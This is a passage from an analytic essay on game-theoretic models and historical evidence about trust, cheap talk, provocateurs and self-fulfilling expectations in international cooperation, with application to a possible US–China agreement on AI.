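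The spiral is much worse when no leader is always dovish. Suppose costs run only from 0 to 50 and μ is 2. Only 4% of leaders are then always hawkish, and the other 96% would be dovish towards a dovish rival. But after ten rounds of the same reasoning, the spiral has made every leader hawkish.

### Why promises may be empty

Telling each other that they would rather have peace might not help the two leaders, for a reason Robert Aumann explained in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. This is an assurance game with a high confidence threshold, because a player does better by cooperating only if the chance that the other will cooperate is above 7/8.

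A player who promises to cooperate wants the other player to believe her whether or not she means it. If she cooperates, she gets 9 instead of 0 when he believes her, and if she races, she gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise in either case, so he learns nothing from it about what she will do. This problem arises whenever a player who races still gains from the other's restraint (T is above P), which is true of every assurance game as defined here.

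*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, considers messages that are free, private and not binding. It proves that when only one side can send them, the listener learns nothing, because every kind of speaker wants the listener to cooperate.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way round the objection in 2004, and they explain it again in *The Hobbesian Trap*. Leaders want their rival to be dovish, but those who match their rival also want to know what the rival is going to do. Some care more about this knowledge than others, so different types can have reason to say different things. Each leader says either "hawk" or "dove", and then they act:

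- if both say "hawk", both are dovish;
- if one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both are hawkish;
- if both say "dove", the most aggressive leaders are hawkish and the rest are dovish.

A leader who says "hawk" makes a hawkish response more likely but can always predict the response. This suits leaders who are fairly tough but not greedy. Very tough leaders say "dove" in the hope of exploiting the other leader, while peaceable leaders say it because they want peace. If both leaders say "dove", each knows that the other is not fairly tough. Ruling out that middle group stops fear from spreading, so peaceable leaders can risk being dovish.

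In the example where everyone was hawkish, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations gives about a 46% chance of peace. If greed is weaker still, with μ at 0.1, the chance rises to about 80%. They proved that the chance approaches 100% as μ approaches zero.

No diplomat uses this code, in which two threats together mean peace, but the example shows that Aumann's objection doesn't prove that talk between rivals is always useless. However, the remedy requires both sides to speak, and it fails if either is likely to be greedy.

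Experimental evidence also counts against the objection. Gary Charness (2000) tested Aumann's conjecture and found that self-serving promises did help players coordinate on the better outcome. *Communication and Conflict Management* (2015) describes a repeated conflict game in which most rivals who had been able to talk stopped spending on conflict, and did not start again when the talking ended. Giving a third party the power to punish them added nothing to this effect.

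### An outsider who wants a conflict

Aumann's objection concerns promises by the players themselves. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), add a third person, whom they call an extremist. The extremist belongs to country A and knows how reluctant A's leader is to be hawkish, but does not know this about B's leader. The extremist's only move is to make a public statement before the two leaders act.

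A hawkish extremist, or provocateur, wants A's leader to be hawkish and B's leader to be dovish, and everybody knows this. One might expect both leaders to ignore such a person. Baliga and Sjöström show that there is an equilibrium in which they do not:

1. A provocation makes B's leader more hawkish, which the provocateur dislikes. It is therefore worth making only if it also turns A's leader from dovish to hawkish.
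2. If A's leader is very aggressive or very peaceful, a provocation changes nothing in A. The provocateur therefore speaks only when A's leader is in between.
3. When B's leader hears the provocation, they infer that A's leader is about to become hawkish. They respond by being hawkish themselves, unless they are always dovish.
4. A's leader expects this response and becomes hawkish out of fear.

A's leader reacts to the statement only because of how it will affect B. The statement contains no threat and doesn't reveal a weapon, and the leader already knows everything the provocateur knows.

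With costs from 0 to 100 and the earlier values of 20 and 60, the provocateur speaks only if the cost to A's leader is between about 34 and 44. After a provocation, B's leader is hawkish with probability 60%, compared with 33% without a provocateur. The overall chance that both leaders are dovish falls from 44% to 36%.

Part of the damage occurs when the provocateur stays silent. The provocateur speaks up when A's leader is wavering and would have been dovish if left alone. After silence, B's leader can rule out that possibility and has slightly more reason to fear that A's leader is a committed hawk. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue. A second provocateur, in country B, does not necessarily make matters worse, because they can reveal information about B's leader that makes A's leader harder to provoke.

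One of their examples is the terrorist attack on Mumbai in November 2008, which raised tensions when Pakistan's president wanted better relations with India. Indian officials distinguished clearly between Pakistan's civilian government, which they believed was not involved, and the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence agency. In the model, a provocation can work even when everyone knows it came from a third party. But real provocations of this kind are acts of violence, which do much more than send a message.

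Neither leader gains by ignoring the provocateur alone, since the other will still react. They could agree to ignore the provocation together, but an appeal for calm is open to Aumann's objection. Even a leader who plans to be hawkish would call for calm, so the appeal doesn't reveal the leader's plans. A leader who lets a provocation pass may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 presidential election partly because of his handling of the hostage crisis in Iran.

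The basic model always has another equilibrium, in which everyone ignores the provocateur's words, so the theory shows only that words can cause a conflict. If leaders gain enough popularity at home by reacting aggressively, and some further conditions hold, this equilibrium disappears and a provocation has an effect whenever A's leader is wavering.

### Why the type of game matters

The provocateur succeeds because the leaders' actions are strategic complements, meaning that each leader has more reason to be hawkish when the other is more likely to be. This holds when fear is stronger than greed (d is larger than μ). If greed is stronger, the actions are strategic substitutes, as in the game of chicken, and a wavering leader does the opposite of what they expect from the rival. A provocation that made B's leader more hawkish would then make A's leader back down. The provocateur wants neither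 result, so they have no reason to speak.

A dovish extremist, or pacifist, is in the reverse position. In a game like chicken, a peace rally in country A can persuade A's leader to back down, though B's leader becomes more hawkish as a result. When actions are complements, the pacifist wants both leaders to be dovish whatever their costs, and so would always send the calming message. The leaders ignore it because they can learn nothing from it.

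So the theory predicts that in an assurance game, hostile words can do harm and peaceful words from a known pacifist do no good. Baliga and Sjöström find that the results still hold when there is a little uncertainty about which kind of game B's leader is playing, but provocation stops working if B's leader is too likely to back down in response to aggression.

### A provocateur and a sincere expert

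A sincere expert who doubts that an agreement will last influences leaders differently from a provocateur, even if the two sound alike. The provocateur chooses words for their effect and speaks only when A's leader is wavering, which is why B's leader finds the words informative. The expert reports what the evidence suggests, good or bad, whether or not anyone is wavering. The expert's silence is also less revealing, since the expert may simply have nothing to report.

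A sincere expert can therefore reassure as well as alarm. Suppose an expert knows the cost to A's leader and always reports it truthfully. In the example above, a report that the cost is 70 would show that A's leader is always dovish, and the chance that B's leader will be hawkish would fall from 33% to 20%. A report that the cost is 10 would raise that chance to 60%.

If the expert truthfully reported a cost of 40, however, two equilibria would be possible. If B expected A's leader to be hawkish, B's leader would be hawkish with probability 60%, which would be enough to make A's leader hawkish. If B expected A's leader to be dovish, the probability would be only 20%, and A's leader would be dovish. The facts in the report would not determine which equilibrium occurred. The expert's presentation of them might then influence the leaders, such as whether the headline predicted peace or conflict.

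Provocateurs also need inside knowledge. Baliga and Sjöström consider an extremist who does not know what A's leader is like. This extremist cannot be sure that a provocation will work, since A's leader might stay dovish while B's turns hawkish. A provocation is more likely to work when tensions are already high. Many outside commentators know no more than this extremist, and those who want peace could make the same mistake.

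### Testing third-party messages

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested this theory with 200 people at a university in Mexico City. Two players each chose between actions labelled A and B, which stood for hawkish and dovish. If both were dovish, each got 95 points. A player who was dovish alone got 10. A hawkish player got 105 points against a dove or 95 against another hawk, minus a private cost that was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 95. Given these payoffs, about 79% of players should have chosen the same action they expected from the other player.

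In the first half of the experiment, 101 people played without a third party, 46 in groups with a peacemaker and 53 in groups with a provocateur. They played 12 paid rounds, with partners and roles drawn at random each time. The third party saw one player's cost and then announced "A" or "B" to both players. Everyone knew what the third party stood to gain.

| Third party | Hawkish messages | Hawkish choices by the two players |
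|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.4% |
| Peacemaker | 8.9% | 18.5% |
| Provocateur | 49.5% | 33.8% |

The theory predicts that provocateurs will send hawkish messages only when the player whose cost they know is wavering, which is about 11% of the time. The provocateurs actually sent them about half the time, and the cost they had seen made no significant difference. The players could therefore learn nothing about each other from the messages.

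The players responded to the messages anyway, acting more hawkishly after a hawkish message than they would have with no third party, and less hawkishly after a dovish one. A dovish message worked about as well from a provocateur as from a peacemaker, so the players did not seem to care what the sender wanted. Evdokimov and Garfagnini conclude that the messages acted as focal points, as Schelling had suggested. A player who hears "B" learns nothing about the other player's cost, but may expect the other to choose B because both heard it.

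This is encouraging for peacemakers, whose messages should in theory have had no effect, but it suggests that careless talk could also do harm, since the messages changed behavior without containing any information. The result did not fully hold in the second half of the experiment, when the 101 people who had started without a third party played another 12 paid rounds with one. They still responded to provocateurs, but their reactions to hawkish and dovish messages from peacemakers did not differ significantly. That comparison is weak because peacemakers sent very few hawkish messages.

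### Recommended play and minimum effort

Other experiments find that people follow messages that contain no information. Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler (2005) had people play a version of chicken after a message pointed to one of the two equilibria. The players tended to follow the message even when they could see that a mechanical spinner had chosen it. A message from another participant had a stronger effect than the spinner only if that participant had earned the role on merit. If the same is true of governments, an expert's reputation may add to the influence of a statement that contains nothing new.

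People do not follow every recommendation, though. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich (2010) gave private recommendations to people playing the game of chicken. Most players followed them only if doing so was in their own interest and the recommendations led to better results than the game's ordinary equilibria. John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio (1992) had earlier found that players were less willing to follow a recommendation if it was for an equilibrium that paid everyone less.

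In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) asked pairs of people to negotiate over how to share a resource, in some cases through a mediator. Participants were more honest with the mediator than with each other, as theory predicts, but they reached peaceful agreements no more often. Even small lies were enough to disrupt the most peaceful equilibrium.

The best-known experiments on this kind of coordination involve no third party. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had students in groups of 14 to 16 choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7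 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

Every effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, so this is an assurance game with many players and seven levels of cooperation. In the first round, nearly a third of the students chose 7. The experimenters announced only the lowest number after each round, and within a few rounds it had fallen to 1 in every group. By the tenth round, 72% of the students were choosing 1. No one had advised them to expect failure, but the announced minimum was a public signal, and a few cautious students were enough to make it discouraging.

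When the same two students played together repeatedly, most pairs came to choose the highest effort level. This is encouraging for an agreement between two governments, but much less so for one that requires a dozen governments.

Advice can prevent the collapse in larger groups. Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher (2009) let players of a minimum-effort game leave advice for later players. The advice worked best when the experimenters gave it to everyone and read it aloud, so that all the players knew the others had heard it.

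### Pessimistic and optimistic messages

In Evdokimov and Garfagnini's study, provocateurs sent hawkish and dovish messages in nearly equal numbers, and the overall share of hawkish choices was 2.6 percentage points lower than with no third party. This implies, as a rough estimate, that dovish messages lowered hawkish play by about five points more than hawkish messages raised it. The overall change was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the two effects were about the same size.

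The reported averages imply that the peacemakers' dovish messages cut the share of hawkish choices from 36% to below 17%. People are also reluctant to follow recommendations that leave everyone worse off. Together, these findings suggest that pessimistic messages don't influence two players more than optimistic ones do. A pessimistic message has to overcome both players' existing preference for the outcome that an optimistic message points to.

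In larger groups, pessimistic messages affect the outcome more easily than optimistic ones. In the minimum-effort game, an optimistic message has to convince every player to raise earnings, while a pessimistic one can lower everyone's earnings if a single player believes it.

A hawkish message in the Mexican experiment was a single letter, which a player could take as an instruction, a suggestion or a prediction. An expert who doubts an agreement, by contrast, usually gives reasons and does not recommend conflict. The experiments do not show how players would respond to someone who said cooperation would probably fail but was still worth trying.

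### When peace talks leak

Third parties can also influence rivals by revealing what the rivals have said to each other. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov study this in a model of two groups that repeatedly play an assurance game. Each group is either "normal" and would be peaceful if its rival were, or "bad" and always fights. People remember only their own last encounter, and they sometimes mistake peace for aggression or the reverse. Before each encounter, one side can spend resources to send the other a private message of reassurance.

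In their analysis, private reassurance makes conflict between normal groups less likely to start, but does not affect how long a conflict lasts. A conflict ends only when somebody mistakes an aggressive act for a peaceful one. If that happens 10% of the time, the average conflict lasts ten periods.

Now suppose there is some chance of a leak, after which everyone learns about one side's offer of reassurance and what happened next. If the offer led to peace, both groups may cooperate from then on, which Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call a peace trap. If it led to conflict, both may give up on reassurance for good, which they call a conflict trap. However small the chance of a leak, both traps are possible under some conditions. Which one occurs depends on how people respond to the news. The paper therefore recommends public pledges where audiences would treat one success as a reason to keep cooperating,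 and private channels where they would not.

In this model, a public success is better evidence than a public failure. Bad groups always fight, so an encounter in which both sides kept the peace proves that neither is bad. A failure proves only that at least one side fought, and a normal group may have done so out of fear. People who then conclude that peace is impossible are reading more into the failure than it shows, but their belief will be self-fulfilling because it will lead normal groups to fight out of fear.

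The paper also claims that leaks can make conflicts last longer, but its proof has a problem. The proof relies on cases where a normal sender sends a costly reassuring message and then fights anyway. Bad senders fight too, so a receiver who gets the message is certain to be attacked and should never cooperate. Yet the proof assumes that the receiver sometimes cooperates. The conflict trap doesn't depend on this step, because mutual conflict is always an equilibrium of an assurance game.

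### From students to governments

The participants in Mexico City earned about $14 each for 75 minutes, roughly three times the local daily minimum wage, but they didn't risk anything they already had. A government that misjudges its rival could lose a war, so it has reason to ignore a message that contains no information. It can also pay people to find out whether its rival is ignoring the message too.

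The participants also knew much less about each other than governments do. They met anonymously, changed partners every round and could not ask questions. A single letter from a third party was all that two partners had in common, and a focal point should matter most when people share so little. Washington and Beijing have decades of shared history, so any new statement should matter less to them. The size of the effects in Mexico is therefore a poor guide to their size in diplomacy.

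Experiments are well suited to showing that a mechanism exists because, as a paper from the Shorenstein Center notes, they can identify causes with more precision and certainty than most other methods. Evdokimov and Garfagnini compared the same game with and without a message, which nobody could do for a Cold War speech. They found that a public message can change behaviour even when it reveals no information and the speaker's bias is known. Higher stakes would not necessarily remove this effect, because a player who expects the other to follow the message has good reason to follow it too, and that reason gets no weaker when both have more to lose.

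Leaders also have to answer to people at home, a pressure the experiments left out. A student who ignored a provocation could lose at most 85 points in a round, worth less than a dollar. A president who believes a provocation means nothing may still respond if voters would see restraint as weakness, and the rival government will take that into account.

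## International relations research on trust and self-fulfilling expectations

Governments base their judgment of a rival on its weapons, its past conduct and years of debate among their own officials. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much of the resulting distrust is mistaken. Experts who add to this distrust could wreck agreements that both sides want if most of it is mistaken, but they are mainly reporting the truth if most of it is justified.

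### Fear or ambition

Jervis defines a security dilemma as a situation in which the measures that make one state safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also seize German trade and colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, thought that a superior German fleet would put Britain at risk of conquest, but that British superiority posed no such danger to Germany. He was right about conquest but overlooked the threat to Germany's trade and colonies.

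The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't notice it. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any country which claimed the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was proof of Soviet aggression. But a frightened Soviet Union would have objected too, so the objection could not show whether it was aggressive or afraid.

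Jervis's book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two models of how conflicts between states grow. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each arms because the other does and takes the other's weapons as evidence of hostility. Concessions can reduce the tension. In the deterrence model, one of the states wants to expand and treats concessions as a sign of weakness, so only firmness will stop it. Using either remedy in the wrong situation makes the conflict worse.

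Germany between the wars may have been an example of each case in turn. After 1918 France demanded a great deal of security, kept a large army and moved quickly against any German assertiveness. Jervis thinks this may have caused needless hostility in the 1920s. Many British leaders had concluded that the First World War was a spiral, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. That policy would have suited an insecure Germany, but it "helped destroy Europe".

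An expert who publicly doubts a rival's good faith faces the same problem. The doubts add to the fear that drives a spiral, but they may be the most useful thing anyone says if the rival is expansionist.

Even an accurate view of the rival may not end a conflict. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception and treat conflicts that arise from competition for security as a separate kind. Better information about motives could end the first kind, but in the second, each state may understand the other's fear and still be unable to protect itself without increasing it. Biggs similarly distinguished true self-fulfilling prophecies from conventions that people understand but cannot abandon on their own.

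### Signals that a cheat would not send

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a belief about what the other side wants. He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, which in the notation used here means that its R is above its T. Distrusting a state means suspecting that its T is above its R, so that it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

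A state can try to correct that suspicion with a costly signal, an action that a state planning to cheat would not take. Kydd (2000) found that this reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

An invented example shows why a concession can fail to reassure a rival even when it requires a large sacrifice. Suppose a trustworthy government has the payoffs used earlier (R = 10, T = 6, P = 3, S = 0), and an untrustworthy one has the same payoffs except that T = 12. Unless something reassures the rival, it will race, and either government will get 3. A concession that persuaded the rival to restrain would raise the trustworthy government's payoff by 7, to 10, and the untrustworthy government's by 9, to 12, because the latter would then race alone. If making the concession reduced both governments' payoffs equally, the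 untrustworthy one would be willing to make any concession the trustworthy one would, so the rival would learn nothing. But if the concession were to scrap weapons useful mainly for attack, and this reduced the trustworthy government's payoff by 2 and the untrustworthy government's by 10, only the trustworthy government would gain by making it.

The end of the Cold War is Kydd's main example of reassurance, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how fast expectations can change. In 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed that both superpowers give up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had many such missiles in place and the United States had none yet, so many specialists thought he had designed the offer to be refused. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first new American missiles arrived in Europe. In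 December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty on nearly those terms. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles. They also let each other's inspectors in, which Soviet leaders had resisted for decades.

Gorbachev went further in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. An invasion of the West would have required those tanks, so withdrawing them would have hurt a state planning to attack far more than one planning only to defend itself. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. When a reporter in Moscow asked him in May 1988 whether he still thought so, he said he had been talking about another time.

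Experts' pessimism in the early 1980s did not prevent the treaty. It may have delayed the signing, but the obvious change between the walkout and the signing was in the Soviet leadership. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (2000) put more weight on economics. They argue that the Soviet Union was falling behind and could no longer afford the contest, which would make Gorbachev's concessions a retreat as well as a signal. The two explanations are compatible, because a state that gives up the means of attack for economic reasons still becomes less able to attack.

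Kydd argues that most Western mistrust of the Soviet Union in the 1940s was justified, because Stalin's government was not trustworthy as he defines the term. He therefore does not think the Cold War began through a misunderstanding. If he is right, earlier reassurance from the West would have done little good, and an observer who predicted in 1946 that cooperation would fail was correct.

### Rules and identities

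Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains how states can cooperate with no government above them and without much trust. International institutions inform each government about what the others are doing, make later agreements easier to reach, and give every member a reputation to lose, but they rarely force governments to act. Governments come to expect certain conduct from each other because the institution makes that conduct normal and visible.

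Keohane's case of the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974, resembles Merton's bank run. The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 reduced the world's oil supply by only a few per cent, but companies and governments bought extra oil in case of a shortage, and prices more than doubled. When Iraq and Iran went to war in September 1980, the market again lost a large amount of oil. This time the agency's members agreed to draw on their stocks and discourage panic buying, and prices rose much less. Keohane gives the agency some of the credit, though unusually high stocks and falling demand for oil may also have limited the increase.

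An institution of this kind could protect an AI agreement from pessimistic commentary by giving governments regular inspection reports, perhaps monthly, so that they rely less on outsiders' guesses. Keohane's argument also implies that doubts do the most damage before an institution exists, when there are no reports and no government has a record of compliance.

Alexander Wendt's *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) argues that self-fulfilling expectations can also shape what states want. He imagines two actors, Ego and Alter, who meet with no history and no reason to be friends or enemies. Ego makes a gesture, Alter guesses what it means and responds, and Ego interprets the response. If each treats the other as a threat for long enough, they create real hostility, as both come to see themselves as rivals and define their interests accordingly.

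Kydd and Wendt both discuss Gorbachev and point to many of the same actions, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan and unequal arms cuts. Kydd thinks these actions revealed what the Soviet leadership already wanted. Wendt thinks such actions can also change what both sides want, because a state whose enemy stops behaving like one has to reconsider its own role. Historians would find it hard to tell the two accounts apart, since both predict that the Americans would be suspicious at first and relax later.

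This difference affects how long the effect of expert doubts could last. If doubts only lower a government's estimate of its rival, good inspections can raise it again. But if years of hostile talk have taught officials to value beating the rival for its own sake, the talk has lowered R or raised T, and inspections can't reverse that.

Wendt admits that if even one state is a predator, the others must prepare to defend themselves, even if they are peaceful. Mutual hostility can therefore start from one side's real aggression.

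### The realist reply

Realists doubt that distrust between great powers is often a mistake. John Mearsheimer, in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), starts from the claim that states can never be certain of each other's intentions. Trusting the wrong rival may lead to a state's destruction, so governments prepare for the worst and look for chances to gain power. Jervis also notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a government that reads its rival correctly today may face different leaders later. The INF Treaty, for example, lasted only until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

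Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the opposing view, that peaceful states should always be able to find a signal whose sacrifice is large enough for others to believe and small enough to risk. The invented example above suggests how this could fail. If scrapping the weapons had meant losing 8, the trustworthy government would have kept them, because reassurance was worth only 7.

A second realist argument concerns relative gains. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, wrote a state's utility as

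U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is how much it cares about the gap between them. Apply this to the example in which R is 10, T is 6, P is 3 and S is 0 for both governments. Mutual restraint and mutual racing leave no gap, so R and P stay the same. A government that races alone gets 6 while its rival gets 0, which makes T worth 6 + 6k and S worth −6k.

The confidence threshold then becomes (3 + 6k)/7. It is 0.43 when a government ignores the gap, 0.64 when k is 0.25, and 0.86 when k is 0.5. When k is above two thirds, T exceeds R and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could agree completely about the dangers of AI and the quality of inspections, and still race because each cares so much about staying ahead. Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this concern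 weakens as more states take part, because a loss to one rival matters less among many. He accepted that it can be serious between two states, so it could be a serious obstacle to an AI agreement that depends mostly on Washington and Beijing.

Randall Schweller (1996), in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*, argues that if every state wanted only security, there would be little to fear and little reason for conflict. In his view, states arm because some of their neighbours really do want more than they have. If he is right, the security dilemma explains far fewer wars than Jervis supposed.

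The realist position has trouble explaining why American leaders became much less afraid of Soviet intentions so quickly in the 1980s. Those intentions were no easier to know in 1988 than in 1983, and both countries still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Governments can therefore become less worried about each other's intentions even though they can never be certain of them.

### Prediction or cause

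Most of these disputes are about whether a failure of cooperation was avoidable. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (1997), Deborah Larson defines an opportunity for agreement as missed if there was at least one alternative that the parties preferred, or would have preferred, to no agreement. If no such alternative existed, the governments were in deadlock and a forecast of failure was simply accurate.

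By Biggs's test, beliefs caused the failure only if different beliefs would have changed the outcome. Showing that a better alternative existed isn't enough, because one also exists in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever it expects the other to do. The best evidence comes from periods when beliefs changed while weapons and resources stayed roughly the same, or from records of what leaders said in private about their rival's likely response.

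Such evidence exists for the hydrogen bomb. Some American scientists hoped in 1949 that the Soviet Union might hold back if the United States did. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from building it. He believed Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. If he was right, American predictions of a Soviet hydrogen bomb were not self-fulfilling.

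The Soviet biological weapons programme is harder to classify. President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969, and both superpowers signed the convention banning them in 1972, though it had no inspection system. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, who became a senior manager in it, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991. A false belief about American cheating therefore helped to justify Soviet cheating. Alibek's account of his colleagues' beliefs doesn't establish whether the programme would have stopped if its leaders had known the truth, or what the Politburo wanted.

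Kydd argues that observers who see a conflict should become more suspicious of the states involved, even though trustworthy states sometimes fight. As an invented example, suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that both rivals are trustworthy. If trustworthy pairs end up in conflict 30% of the time and other pairs 90% of the time, seeing a conflict should lower that chance to 25%. A race is likewise evidence for the realist view but not proof of it, because two trustworthy states can also end up in one.

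### Nuclear forecasts that did not come true

Theories about politics can affect the politics they describe. Houghton (2009), in *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations*, examines three such theories. The democratic peace holds that democracies do not fight each other, and the commercial peace holds that trade prevents war. He argues that both are self-fulfilling because leaders who believe them act in ways that help make them true. He argues that the third, a "clash of civilizations", has so far been self-negating but could still become self-fulfilling.

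Belief in the democratic peace might be self-fulfilling if it led democratic leaders to trust each other more. But the theory could also be true for reasons unrelated to the belief. Democracies rarely, if ever, fought each other long before political scientists developed the theory and presidents cited it. Houghton's examples make it plausible that the belief helped sustain the peace, but they do not show how much it contributed.

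Forecasts of nuclear proliferation are easier to check because they included numbers. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975, five countries had openly built nuclear weapons, Israel was widely believed to have done so, and India had exploded a device that it called peaceful. Even with Israel and India included, the total was seven, less than half of Kennedy's lower figure for that year. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built a few and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

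Kennedy had said this would happen "unless we are successful", and his fears helped to motivate nonproliferation policy. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial test ban later in 1963. After China's first test in 1964, an American committee under Roswell Gilpatric urged a much greater effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The United States later pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes. On this account, the forecast was self-defeating because it helped to prevent the spread it predicted.

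Jacques Hymans gives a different explanation in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He argues that few leaders have ever wanted the bomb badly enough to build it, and that forecasters confused the ability to build a weapon with the wish to have one. If so, many of the expected nuclear states would not have built weapons even without the warnings, and the warnings deserve less credit. Each explanation probably holds for some countries. South Korea and Taiwan had programmes to give up, but many countries on the forecasters' lists never started one.

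Neither explanation supports the fear that gloomy forecasts must produce the outcome they describe. Countries that heard in 1963 that 20 others would soon have the bomb had a reason to build their own, but most did not. But Kennedy was warning about what would happen without an agreement, which gave governments a reason to seek one. A prediction that an agreement will fail gives them no such reason unless it also identifies something they can fix.

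### How experts changed what seemed possible

Experts have also made arms control look more feasible. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces the idea of nuclear arms control to a group of American strategists and scientists, including Schelling, who worked at RAND, Harvard, MIT and similar places in the late 1950s. They argued that two enemies could share an interest in avoiding nuclear war and could limit their weapons without first becoming friends. They also argued, counterintuitively, that missile defences could be dangerous because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences.

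Adler calls such a group an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share both knowledge and an idea of what policy should achieve. The group could not test its theories, because nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides. This gave the experts unusual influence over leaders' expectations about such a war and about a nuclear-armed rival.

The ideas reached Moscow slowly. Several members of the group took posts in the Kennedy administration, and American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued against missile defences at a summit in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was indignant because he considered defence plainly moral. Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted each to two defensive sites. Adler sees the treaty as the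 point when an idea that began with American experts became an expectation shared by both governments.

Soviet leaders also had practical reasons to sign. Their own defences did not work well, and they could expect to face a better American system, which the US Senate had allowed to go ahead in 1969 by the narrowest possible margin. It is therefore unclear whether the experts mainly changed Soviet minds or mainly gave both governments a respectable way to do what had become convenient. Even if they mainly did the latter, they supplied the specific limit the two sides agreed on.

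If experts can lead governments to consider an agreement, they can presumably also lead them to rule one out. Adler's history suggests that this would take more than public comment. The strategists he studied had influence because they held office, briefed ministers and met their Soviet counterparts for years. Doubt about an agreement would be more dangerous if it spread in the same way, until officials in both capitals took it for granted, than if it appeared only in newspapers.

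### What Americans and Chinese think the other believes

Most of this research relies on a few historical cases, in which researchers cannot measure beliefs directly, as they can with surveys. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) used six surveys conducted between 2014 and 2016 to study second-order beliefs (what people think others believe) about climate change. The samples included 1,659 members of the Chinese public, two national American samples of 1,815 and 2,073, about a thousand scholars of international relations, and roughly a hundred congressional staff.

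People in both China and the United States underestimated how many others accepted that global warming was happening. They also showed egocentric bias, a tendency to think that other people share one's own views. Americans in a separate online sample guessed that the Chinese public was less likely than the American public to believe global warming was happening, but 98% of respondents in the Chinese survey said it was, compared with 75% in one of the national American surveys. Congressional staff, whose jobs depend on knowing what voters think, underestimated public support for regulating carbon dioxide.

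Some of the questions concerned an actual agreement from November 2014, in which the United States promised to cut its carbon pollution by 26% by 2025 and China promised to stabilise its own by 2030. Both goals were voluntary. The table shows how many Americans expected each country to meet its goal.

| Respondents | United States will comply | China will comply |
|---|---|---|
| American public | 64% | 47% |
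| International relations scholars | 48% | 37% |

The scholars were more pessimistic than the public about both countries. Members of the public who thought the United States would comply with the agreement guessed that 59% of Americans shared their view. Those who expected it to break its promise guessed that 40% of Americans thought it would comply. Both guesses were below the actual share of 64%.

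The researchers then told a random group of Americans the true Chinese figure of 98%. This raised their support for the agreement by an average of 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a small but statistically significant effect. Part of it seems to have come from a change in what the respondents thought Chinese citizens expected of their own government. Mildenberger and Tingley attribute "nearly 40%" of the effect to this change, but they estimate its contribution at 0.09 points, about a quarter of 0.35.

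This is the most direct evidence that second-order beliefs affect support for an international agreement, and it suggests that a single fact doesn't change people's support much. All the participants were American. They heard only good news about China, so the experiment cannot show whether bad news would have lowered support by more than 0.35. Public opinion in China is weak evidence of what the Chinese government will do, so a forecast from a respected expert on Chinese policy might have more effect.

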